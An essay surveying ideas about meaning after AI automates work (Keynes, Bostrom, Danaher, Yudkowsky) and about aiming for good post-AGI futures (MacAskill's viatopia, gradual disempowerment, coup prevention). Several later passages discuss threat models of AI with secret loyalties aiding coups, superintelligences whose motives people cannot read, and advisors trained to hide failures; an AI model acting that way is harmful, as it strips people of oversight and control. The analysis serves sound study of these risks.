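If Karnofsky is right, a reader's distaste for an imagined society is weak evidence that people would dislike living in it. A medieval farmer might well have recoiled from an account of a modern city in which hardly anyone grows food or knows the neighbours. But distaste can also be a fair response to a problem the writer overlooked, such as that nobody in the society needs anybody else. Writers could find out which applies by asking readers what they would miss and checking whether the imagined society rules it out.

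## Life when human work is no longer needed

If AI did all the work anyone needs done and governments found a way to share the income, people would have food, homes, medicine and a great deal of free time, but they might still not live well. Economists and philosophers worried about this long before computers could hold a conversation.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In 1930, as the Great Depression set in, the British economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He predicted that within a century people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich, provided they avoided major wars and rapid population growth. He expected the struggle for subsistence to be over or nearly over by then. People would share the remaining work in weeks of about 15 hours, because most of them would need to do some work to feel content.

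Keynes's income forecast has held up well, despite the Second World War. Income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and seven times in the United States. His forecast of working hours was much too low. Full-time employees still work 35 to 40 hours a week, down from the high 40s.

Keynes's forecast was less wrong about the hours people work over a lifetime. Someone who worked 47 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, from the age of 14 to 65 worked about 120,000 hours. Someone who works 37 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, from 21 to 65 works about 75,000. Keynes's 15-hour week, worked 50 weeks a year from 14 to 65, would come to about 38,000. On this rough count, lifetime hours have fallen slightly more than half as much as he expected.

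Keynes himself identified part of the reason people kept working. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above others. A house on the best street is a positional good, valuable partly because other people can't have it, so doubling everyone's income wouldn't let more people live there. New products and the pleasure some people take in their jobs probably explain much of the rest.

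Keynes called job losses from labour-saving inventions "technological unemployment" and thought they would be temporary. Leisure worried him more. As Wladawsky-Berger recounts, Keynes thought humanity's new challenge would be to use its freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He cited the wives of rich men, many of whom, he claimed, had nervous breakdowns after wealth took away their traditional tasks. But most professions also shut those women out, so exclusion may explain their unhappiness better than leisure does. Most later evidence about life without work has a similar problem.

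### Bostrom's solved world

In the future Keynes imagined, people would still cook, study and raise their own children. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), written as a week of lectures by a fictional Professor Bostrom, Bostrom imagines a world where even these efforts are unnecessary. He assumes that superintelligence has arrived safely, that people govern themselves well and that technology has reached its practical limits. He makes these assumptions to remove every practical problem and see which of the things people value would remain, not to predict the future.

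Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". The usual remedy is a culture of leisure, in which schools teach people to enjoy sport, art and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Under "deep redundancy", people lose the practical reasons for most of their leisure activities too. A man who runs to protect his heart could take a pill that protects it better. A woman who studies French to speak it could have the knowledge added to her brain overnight. Someone who enjoys shopping for clothes could use an AI that predicts her taste more accurately than she can.

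Parenting is a harder case. A robot that never tires or loses its temper might look after a child better than either parent. Parents who insisted on doing everything themselves would then be putting their own satisfaction ahead of the child's welfare. But a child may want her father's attention because it is his, and a machine can handle chores such as changing nappies at night without replacing that relationship.

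Whenever a person does something for its result, a sufficiently advanced machine can deliver that result with less effort. The activity still has a point only if the person also wants to do it themselves.

Bostrom also supposes that people can alter their own minds, so nobody need ever feel bored. He is more concerned that a life could feel wonderful and still lack something of value. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, instead expects that if people survive and remain human, they "won't be all that different", however incomprehensible the world becomes. Evidence about today's retired and unemployed people is far more useful if Chapman is right.

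### What would still be worth doing

Bostrom proposes five sources of value that could survive in a solved world. The last column lists doubts that a sceptic might raise.

| Source of value | Example | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Joy far beyond what present brains can feel | A drug could supply it to someone who does nothing |
| Rich experience | Seeing beauty or understanding a deep truth | It can be entirely passive |
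| Activity for its own sake | Dancing, or a walk to nowhere in particular | Nothing depends on it |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing a mountain without using a helicopter | The climber can drop the goal whenever she likes |
| Social and cultural ties | Keeping a promise or a family tradition | People may come to prefer the company of machines |

An artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts in order to have something to aim at. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole, but she has decided to get it there by the rules of golf. A robot can't do that for her, because then she wouldn't be playing. A natural purpose doesn't depend on anyone's wish for a purpose. A doctor treats malaria because people are ill, and that reason would exist even if she would rather be at home.

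Solving the world's problems would remove most natural purposes, because most of them come from unmet needs. Bostrom thinks some would survive. If a man's late mother hoped that he would keep up a family ritual, a machine can't do it for him. Friends can also give each other purposes. If a friend wants a woman to write a poem without help, and she cares what the friend wants, she has a reason to write it that she didn't invent. Bostrom compares the quieter reasons that come from tradition, beauty and spiritual life to stars, which people can see only after the sun sets.

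The distinction blurs here, because the friend may have formed her wish to give the poet something to do. Bostrom argues convincingly that a solved world could have far more pleasure than ours and much less purpose. It doesn't follow that we should leave the world's problems unsolved, since few people would preserve malaria to give doctors a purpose.

### Games or implants

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people because it is insecure, distributes rewards unfairly and gives employers too much control over workers' lives. He worries more about automation outside the workplace. If machines also make discoveries and solve moral and political problems, people may become passive, receiving benefits they did nothing to bring about.

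He considers two ways to avoid this. One is a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines, through brain implants for example, and become capable enough to keep contributing. This would preserve many of the natural purposes that Bostrom expects to disappear. But it could also bring back the worst of working life, since anyone who refused an upgrade would fall behind, and it would make people's bodies dependent on whoever made the implants.

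Danaher cautiously prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people spend their lives on games, crafts and invented worlds. By "virtual" he means that little of importance depends on the outcome, so chess counts and no headset is required. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Players can still develop skill, show courage and make friends, and people who want different lives can play different games.

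Chess is encouraging evidence that people will keep playing games that machines play better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and enormous numbers of people now play online. A less encouraging example comes from Zhou (2026), *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, in which a friend who had never run Pokémon Blue asked Claude to optimise a "tool-assisted speedrun", a route through the game that software plays as fast as possible. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend had a world record. Chess players ban computer help during games because they want a contest between people, whereas software was always part of this kind of speedrun. People who fill their lives with games will therefore need rules that keep human effort necessary. Most chess players also have jobs, studies or families, so chess can't show whether games would be enough on their own.

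### Yudkowsky's rules for the machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In 2008 and 2009 he also wrote a series of essays on fun theory, his name for the question of what would make a very long life worth wanting. He distrusts visions of heaven in which nothing is left to do. He thinks a good life needs challenges that grow with a person's abilities, and novelty that teaches something of a new kind, which the hundredth level of the same game does not.

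Eliezer Yudkowsky wants people's own choices to determine how their lives go. An AI that repaired every quarrel and corrected every mistake would take that away. He suggests that it should instead change the background conditions, for instance by ending ageing, and leave people to work out the rest among themselves. He wants to avoid a future like the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels, a rich and peaceful civilisation in which artificial Minds make nearly all the important decisions and humans play only a minor part. Yudkowsky would try to build a powerful AI that isn't a person, so that people would experience it more like a law of nature than a brilliant neighbour.

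Bostrom and Danaher mostly ask how people could adapt to machines that do everything. Yudkowsky asks what the machines should refrain from doing, and engineers could build an answer into their designs. But this restraint would hurt some people. Someone whose marriage collapses may resent an AI that could have saved it and chose not to. Restraint may also fail on Bostrom's terms, because a difficulty that the AI could remove at any moment is partly artificial, as a climb would be if the guide could fly the climber to the summit.

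### Is a cure enough?

In 2026 the debate shifted from philosophy to what AI companies were offering the public. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that technology leaders respond to public hostility by promising cures, although people mainly fear that machines will make them unnecessary. A job gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives as well as money. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 64% worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. In other polls, Americans said they would much rather have the government create well-paid jobs than send them money.

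Teslo thinks curing cancer has become the favourite example of AI's benefits because modern societies know how to talk about health and comfort, but have become much less sure how to talk about dignity and purpose as religion and civic life have weakened. She considers curing disease a noble mission, but not worth "a form of permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

Karl Marx was critical of jobs under capitalism, but Jacobin's *Marx Believed Meaningful Work Was Central to the Good Life* (2026), an interview with Jan Kandiyali, presents him as believing that people need recognition for what they contribute to society. A monthly payment can replace a wage without replacing that recognition. This is also a difficulty for Danaher, because contributing to society could be important even if most jobs are bad.

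*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% of about 2,000 Americans rejected a world without work and only 20% welcomed it. Teslo sees this as a rejection of AI that has gone right. But such polls are hard to interpret, and some respondents may have been rejecting poverty instead, because they didn't believe that anyone would go on paying them. Teslo is right that a cure doesn't answer the fear she describes. The cure is still just as valuable, though, and the parent of a child with leukaemia would probably find it easy to choose it.

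In *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, quoted in Hanania's *Humans Were Never in Control* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper observes that futurists expect GDP to rise a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, yet describe a world with little for most people to look forward to. She argues that if AI becomes that powerful, people should be able to use it to build a world they are eager to live in, and should refuse to settle for one they merely accept. Jones's calculations give her some support, because on common assumptions even a vast increase in consumption adds little to the value of life.

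The economist Gabriel Unger, whose essay Wladawsky-Berger summarises, thinks technologists don't realise that "their utopia is other people's dystopia". He suggests that an unsympathetic critic would describe that utopia as living at home on a basic income with AI companions, while one AI writes the children's book reports and another grades them. Unger wants a future of exciting jobs and real relationships. That future is much more appealing, but it requires machines that leave some exciting jobs for people.

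### Control and being necessary

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, found Piper's essay annoying and wrote a reply subtitled "Stop demanding the impossible". His view has plenty of historical support. A medieval peasant had no say over the harvest, the plague or his lord. A modern voter almost never decides an election, and no factory worker can prevent a recession. People have nevertheless found their lives worthwhile because of their families, friends, faith and hobbies, which suggests that a good life doesn't require control over the world.

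A small experiment supports part of this. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of an American nursing home. On one floor they encouraged residents to make their own decisions and gave each of them a plant to look after. On the other floor, the staff looked after the plants and stressed that they were responsible for the residents. Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more active and reported being happier. Because the study compared only two floors, some other difference between them could explain the result. But if the result is right, people need some control over their own lives, though far less than control of the world, and they can suffer even when the carers who do everything for them are kind and competent.

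Hanania's argument overlooks the leverage that peasants had. A lord needed his peasants' grain and labour, so they could sometimes bargain, run away or revolt. Workers gained more influence when they learned to strike. Teslo borrows the term "gradual disempowerment" for the slow loss of such leverage as machines replace people in the economy and in institutions. The experience of past generations shows that people can live well without controlling their rulers, but not how they would fare if their rulers had no use for them.

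### Unemployed, retired and rich

Unemployment provides the most discouraging evidence about life without work. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Men wandered around and lost track of time. Women, who still had households to run, kept more of their routine.

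The villagers were also poor, which could explain much of their despair. Later researchers tried to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. A 1998 study by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same Germans over several years and found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction by much more than the drop in income could explain. But that doesn't prove that people need work. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days hardly changed. They were no longer expected to have a job. If nobody were expected to work, the shame of being unemployed might disappear.

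An experiment in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh points the other way. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly gave some refugees a paid job and others a similar amount of cash. The job improved their mental well-being substantially more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees had few chances to work legally, so most of their neighbours were idle too, which makes shame about being the only one without a job a less likely explanation. The experiment is probably the closest existing test of whether money can replace work. But the refugees had fled terrible violence and couldn't leave the camp freely, and people with safe homes and plenty to do might miss a job much less.

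The evidence on retirement is more encouraging. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov found in 2018 that retirement improved Americans' health and life satisfaction. But Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared people in their early sixties across the United States, England and much of Europe, and concluded that early retirement made their memories worse. Unlike the citizens of a fully automated world, retired people have usually contributed for decades and can feel that they have earned their rest. Many also help look after grandchildren while the parents work.

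Lottery winners are a better test of sudden wealth. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players and found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for over a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. A famous 1978 study found winners no happier than other people, but it included only 22 of them. Other research on Swedish winners found that their annual earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $1 million earned about $10,000 a year less. Wealth doesn't ruin most people. But most winners kept working, and other people still needed their work, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about life after everyone's job has gone.

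### The courtiers of Versailles

Aristocrats are perhaps the closest example of a class that grew up without needing jobs. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, uses them to test the common prediction that relationships will give people meaning once machines do everything else. She points out that before industrialisation few people thought of work as dignified or meaningful in itself. This weakens Teslo's case, because a fairly recent link between work and self-respect could fade. Collier expects relationships to replace work as a source of meaning, but she does not welcome the change.

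Her example is the Duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV. Although he lived at the most brilliant court in Europe, he devoted himself to lawsuits about heraldic emblems and who could wear a certain hat in front of a duke. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. They spent their lives trying to satisfy Keynes's relative needs. The example is somewhat unfair to the idle rich, since Charles Darwin also lived largely on family money. But Darwin still had an enormous discovery to make, which a machine would already have made in Bostrom's solved world.

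The newsletter *The AI singularity … then what?* argues that paradise would not be dull. It cites a film scene in which a screenwriting teacher, told that nothing much happens in real life, shouts that every day people find love, lose it and betray their friends. Much of that drama would survive the end of scarcity. But the court at Versailles had such drama too, and Saint-Simon's concerns there were still petty.

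In *Blahtopias*, Brennan (2026) worries about comfortable worlds that are "just kind of blah". In one example, people spend all day watching videos that an AI has made to suit each viewer, and have little to say to one another because no two people have watched the same thing. Brennan's friends reply that they would choose better and take up blacksmithing, quantum physics or Hindi. Brennan believes them, but thinks they are unusually curious and self-directed, and that most people do better when the society around them makes worthwhile activities easy to find. Children who grew up with such videos might never learn what else they could choose.

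A liberal can object that if people freely prefer the videos, their choice is nobody else's business. Brennan, who has been subjected to other people's ideas about how to live, takes this objection seriously but doubts that everyone who scrolls all day would say it was the life they wanted. The Facebook experiment gives some support to this doubt, because users put a high price on their accounts even though they were slightly happier without them.

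## What to aim for when people disagree about the good

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree deeply about what a very good future would contain. For example, a liberal who defends a lifetime of watching AI-made videos wants a different future from a critic who regrets it. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) argues that making the future very good deserves roughly as much effort as preventing disaster. He is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good.

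### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

*V = S × F.*

Survival, *S*, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without extinction or a permanent loss of power. Flourishing, *F*, is how good the future would then be, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best future people could feasibly reach. He puts *S* above 0.8 and *F* below 0.1, and works through the case where *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1.

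| | *S* | *F* | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flourishing becomes perfect | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Perfecting the future would be worth 36 times as much as removing every risk to survival. Even raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would be worth as much as making survival certain. If *S* were 0.99 and *F* only 0.01, the ratio would be almost 10,000. But the ratio is only 1 when *F* equals *S*, so MacAskill's argument depends on *F* being lower than *S*.

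Nobody can raise either number to 1, so a more practical comparison is between small gains. One extra percentage point of flourishing adds 0.008, while one extra point of survival adds 0.001. Work on survival would therefore be just as valuable if the same money moved *S* eight times as far as it moved *F*. That is quite possible, because safety tests and vaccine stockpiles have a clear purpose, whereas nobody has shown how to make civilisation one point better for the rest of its existence. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, which is why he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

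He has two further arguments for flourishing. Most people have selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe, so they are more likely to neglect the quality of the distant future. And a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, which makes it less likely to flourish afterwards. If so, saving such a world is worth less than the formula suggests.

### A small island

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew will probably succeed if the island is large or if they navigate well. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the island is small and doubt that people will steer towards it.

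Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" to test how small the target is. In this future, a hundred billion people live on Earth or elsewhere, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future, which most people would call a triumph, could still miss most of the value that was possible, in ways its citizens might not notice.

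A future could fall short by being too small. If a good life is worth having wherever it occurs, a galaxy full of such lives could be billions of times more valuable than a solar system full of them. A future could also go wrong in how it treats digital minds, which might greatly outnumber people. Owning them like software could be a terrible wrong. But giving each of them a vote could soon leave humans with no say, which anyone who thinks human values matter in particular would consider a disaster.

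People could also be wrong about well-being. If only conscious experience counts, the best use of resources might be machines that feel bliss and do nothing else. Someone who thinks a good life also needs knowledge and friendship would see a universe of such machines as almost worthless. The disagreement rarely matters today, because both views justify much the same things, such as medicine and schools, but it would matter a great deal to a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds.

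History partly supports this. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often nobody recognised these as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of tens of billions of farm animals a year may cancel out most or all of the improvement in human welfare. A religious conservative and a socialist would both have reasons to call the present world deeply flawed, though quite different ones.

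The case for a small island also depends on multiplying the factors that make a future good. Suppose there are five, each scored from 0 to 1. If four are perfect and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is 0.1. Multiplying makes sense for the number of lives and their average quality, because a miserable population doesn't become better by growing. It is less clearly right for goods like freedom and beauty, where more of one might partly make up for a lack of the other. If such goods add up instead, a single flaw does limited damage and the island is much larger.

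### Doubts about the numbers

On some moral views, value has an upper limit, and one happy, free and peaceful planet would come close to it even if people never filled a galaxy. The utility function that Jones used to weigh growth against extinction works this way for income. With γ = 2, a person today already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that any income could bring. If the value of whole futures followed the same pattern, *F* would be about 0.86. With *S* at 0.8, certain survival would add 0.17 and perfect flourishing only 0.11, which reverses MacAskill's ranking.

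Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view that is so easily satisfied. Even if a view limits how much good things can add, for instance, a large amount of suffering can still spoil the total. This is a reasonable reply, but the sceptic can draw an objection from their own definition of value, which measures a future by the gamble that would be equally good. If common-sense utopia scores 0.1, then an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than that utopia for certain. They stress that hoping for a gamble doesn't make it right to impose one on others. Even so, many people will more readily believe that the score is wrong than that the gamble is better.

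Nobody can measure *F* either, because it depends on societies that don't exist and on moral questions that philosophers haven't settled. The "best feasible" future is defined as what would happen if things went better than in 99.99% of cases. With *S* at 0.8, an estimate of 0.01 for *F* gives flourishing 396 times as much room for improvement as survival, while an estimate of 0.7 gives it 1.7 times as much. MacAskill says he worries about being led astray by such abstract reasoning, and he doesn't recommend abandoning common sense because of it. These doubts don't undermine his weaker conclusion that avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a good future, so it is worth finding out whether anyone can improve the odds of one.

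### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks people know so little about the best future that committing to one now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in such a state the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could thrive, many futures would still be possible, and people would think carefully before making major decisions. Similarly, a student who hasn't chosen a career can know that good health and a broad education will help in most careers.

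Viatopia grew out of the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time, perhaps a very long time, to debate what a flourishing society would be. Forethought presents the long reflection as only one form viatopia could take.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out a paradox in such plans. Making humanity safe may itself require huge, irreversible decisions about world government or the use of AI, which are the decisions the reflection is supposed to inform. For example, the surest way to stop anyone from releasing an engineered virus might be to monitor every laboratory on Earth, but whoever ran the monitoring could then be very hard to remove. Somebody would also have to declare the reflection finished.

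Another weakness of viatopia as a guide is that its definition refers to where it leads, so people with different ideas of a near-best outcome may disagree about whether they have reached viatopia. A religious community, for example, might think an open-ended debate about values had already gone wrong. MacAskill's list of conditions is more useful than the definition, because a government can tell whether it is closing off options without knowing which option is best.

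### Four other aims

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* compares waiting-stage proposals, such as viatopia, with four other groups of visions. The groups overlap, and a society could pursue several at once. The table shows what each group relies on and what is probably its most serious gap.

| Aim | Assumption | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Viatopia and similar | What people learn is worth the delay | Becoming safe may require irreversible decisions |
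| Cooperation through abundance | Nobody can impose terms on the rest, and people want wealth more than rank | Rivals may fight for position before the abundance arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | People can leave a community they dislike | Someone has to enforce that right against the most powerful |
| A bargain with AI systems | People have something that the AI wants or fears | A superintelligence may need nothing from them |
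| Extrapolated preferences | AI can work out what people would want after reflection | Nobody can check its answer |

Drexler's argument about sharing a vastly larger economy belongs in the second row, as does Krier's about cheap bargaining.

Liberal pluralists hold that nobody, however wise, may impose a way of life on others. This would apply even to a superintelligent AI that was sure it had found the right values. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a version of this idea in 1974. According to Infobae's *La historia de las utopías en la ficción* (2026), he wanted a minimal state that protects property, safety and contracts, within which people could form any community they liked as long as nobody had to belong. He asked readers why they were any better placed to design the best possible society for all time than cavemen would have been.

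A right to leave does little for people who have nowhere to go or no means to get there. A child raised in a closed community may never learn that there is an alternative. Digital minds make the right harder to protect, because a designer could create minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. To prevent that, some authority would have to decide which minds people may create, and nobody could leave its reach. Ordinary states already have such a role, but they govern people of roughly equal ability. A court may have much more trouble restraining a community run by a superintelligence.

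A bargain with AI systems is a less ambitious aim. People would accept a limited share of the universe in return for survival and the freedom to live well within it. They might offer to free an AI they still control, or rely on its wish to look trustworthy to other powerful agents. But they would need to know whether the AI intended to keep its word. If they could read its motives that well, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values, and wouldn't need the bargain. The value of the deal also depends on one's moral view. One star would be ample for every person alive, but someone who counts all possible good lives would care mainly about what the AI did with the rest of the universe.

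The idea of extrapolated preferences goes back to Yudkowsky's proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes strongly agreed, and less agreement would be enough to block an action. If it found no agreement, it should visibly stop, and a human "last judge" could veto the result. These precautions are sensible, but they all rely on people noticing an error made by a system that understands them better than they understand themselves.

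Giving everyone a personal AI that extrapolates only its owner's wishes would avoid concentrating so much power in one system, but it might preserve mistakes that nearly everyone shares. In a society of slaveholders, for example, these AIs could help each slaveholder get better prices when trading slaves.

Some disagreements may be easier to resolve than they look. Under a proposal called "stratified utopia", people who care about family, holy places and familiar life would keep Earth and the nearby planets, while those who want to create as much value as possible would use distant galaxies. Both groups could get about 99% of what they want, as long as they kept wanting different things. A group that wanted the whole universe to follow its religion would still object.

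The survey also suggests that many people who argue about visions really disagree about facts. Someone who expects attack to stay easier than defence may accept a single strong authority because rival communities would otherwise destroy each other, while someone who expects defence to become easier has less reason to accept one. Evidence about weapons and security could bring their views closer without changing their moral beliefs.

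### Utopia with humility

MacAskill warns against choosing a final destination, but people also need some picture of what they are working towards. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) tries to provide one without fixing a final destination. Stephen Cave, who directs research on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute. He argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He concludes from the turmoil of the twentieth century that people should keep utopian hopes but pursue them pragmatically and with humility. He asks how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing, a more modest goal than designing the lives people would lead under those conditions.

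China's Great Leap Forward shows why humility matters. From 1958 the government forced farmers into communes and promised enormous harvests. It made reporting failure dangerous, so local officials exaggerated their yields, and the state took grain that the villages needed to eat. Tens of millions of people died. An AI that advised a government could hide failures in the same way if officials trained it to agree with them.

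Small utopias have failed in a similar way. In 1849 the French socialist Étienne Cabet founded a model community, Icaria, in Illinois. Within a few years, Infobae reports, its members were hunting, smoking, drinking and collecting possessions. They wanted something other than the society Cabet had designed for them. He treated this as their fault, tightened the rules and demanded to serve four-year terms as president instead of one-year terms.

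The philosopher SJ Beard goes further than Cave. According to Existential Hope's *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?*, Beard thinks aiming for any final "happy ever after" may be dangerous, and would rather have each generation improve things a little and leave the next one wiser. Small steps are easier to undo. Karl Popper similarly recommended piecemeal reform over redesigning a whole society in 1945. But this approach assumes the next generation will still have the power to correct mistakes, and advanced AI might remove that power within a few years. Small steps can also lead to an outcome nobody chose.

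### How people could lose their influence

According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, most of the danger lies in the transition to a post-AGI future, which few positive visions describe. During that period, AI would be improving quickly, the institutions for managing it would be incomplete, and it would be unsettled who holds power. Sudden dangers such as a coup or a rebellious AI get most of the attention. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without either.

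They start with why large institutions serve people at all. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded mostly by taxes on wages, for example, loses revenue when workers are sick or on strike. People can also refuse to cooperate. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building.

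If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and those that delay may lose to rivals that don't. A government funded by taxes on data centres and defended by machines could ignore its citizens much more easily. Culture could change too, as AI systems write more of what people read and become many people's closest companions. Each replacement might not look alarming on its own, and many would bring cheaper goods or better services.

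Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. People usually restrain companies through the state, and restrain the state through elections, a free press and the threat of withdrawing their labour. If AI-run firms fund the campaigns and AI systems write the news, voters may find it hard to use one institution to correct another. People could gradually lose almost all influence over their future without anyone seizing it.

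One reply is that people would have AI on their side. Faithful advisers could warn their owners of problems years ahead, explain new laws and help millions of people organise, which would give them a real advantage over earlier citizens. But people can understand a problem and still be unable to solve it. Two firms can both understand that replacing their staff will weaken the public, and each will still do it if the other does. Advisers would help most if people used them early, while the public still had bargaining power.

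Another reply is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet they vote, own property and have great influence in most democracies. Norway remains democratic, although its government could live partly on its large oil income instead of its citizens' work. These are good examples, but both depend on institutions that were already strong. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, while many oil-rich states have remained autocracies, though researchers dispute how much oil is to blame. Pensioners live under governments that still need their children's labour. The examples suggest that people could stay in charge if the law protected their votes and their share of the wealth before their labour lost its value.

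Ordinary people might accept less influence in exchange for comfort and security, but they couldn't reverse the exchange later if the comfort stopped. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, was still pessimistic in 2025 after a workshop on the subject. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* quotes his view that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI".

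### Steps that rival aims share

People who disagree about what future to aim for could still support some of the same measures now. Better tools for reasoning and negotiation are an obvious candidate, because pluralists need them to settle disputes between communities and anyone who wants a long reflection needs them to reflect well.

Preventing a small group from seizing power would help nearly every aim. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists three ways AI could make coups easier: systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best military or strategic AI. It recommends building AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, and buying military AI from several suppliers. AI that refuses illegal orders would preserve some of the protection that the soldiers in Moscow provided. Cooperation and pluralism fail if one group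 can dictate terms, and a group that controlled the AI could decide whose preferences it extrapolates.

Laws could also expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson suggested a limit of 19 years, arguing that no generation may bind the next. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements in the 1960s. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought thinks temporary rules would also suit rights for AI systems, where nobody yet knows the right answer. Such rules fit well with viatopia and pluralism, but not with a bargain with AI, which is worth little to either side if it might lapse.

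Governments could also leave open the question of who owns space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed that energy first could turn a brief lead into a permanent one. A treaty that required international consent for large claims would keep some of that wealth available for communities that want to live apart. It would also let people offer AI systems a share as part of a bargain, which they couldn't do if a company already owned it.

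Research on reading an AI's motives would make personal agents safer to rely on and help with both bargains and extrapolation, which fail if people can't tell what the system is really doing. For someone who can't choose between the aims, this research may be the most useful technical work.

Slowing down AI development would give people more time for all of this, but it is harder to arrange because the United States and China may each fear that the other will race ahead. Forethought suggests that China might let the United States lead in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. It argues that the United States should want to make this promise, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous economy is better than an 80% chance of owning all of it. The two options have the same expected size, so the guaranteed share appeals less to a leader who wants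 to dominate his rivals, as with Drexler's argument.

Some of these measures also conflict. A single international project to build superintelligence could control the pace and prevent a race, but whoever captured it might control the world. Spreading the technology widely avoids that danger but makes it easier for terrorists to obtain. According to the survey, pluralism is preferable, and the main reason to reconsider would be evidence that defensive technology can't overcome the attackers' advantage. If attackers keep that advantage, communities that want to live differently may have to accept a strong central authority to survive.
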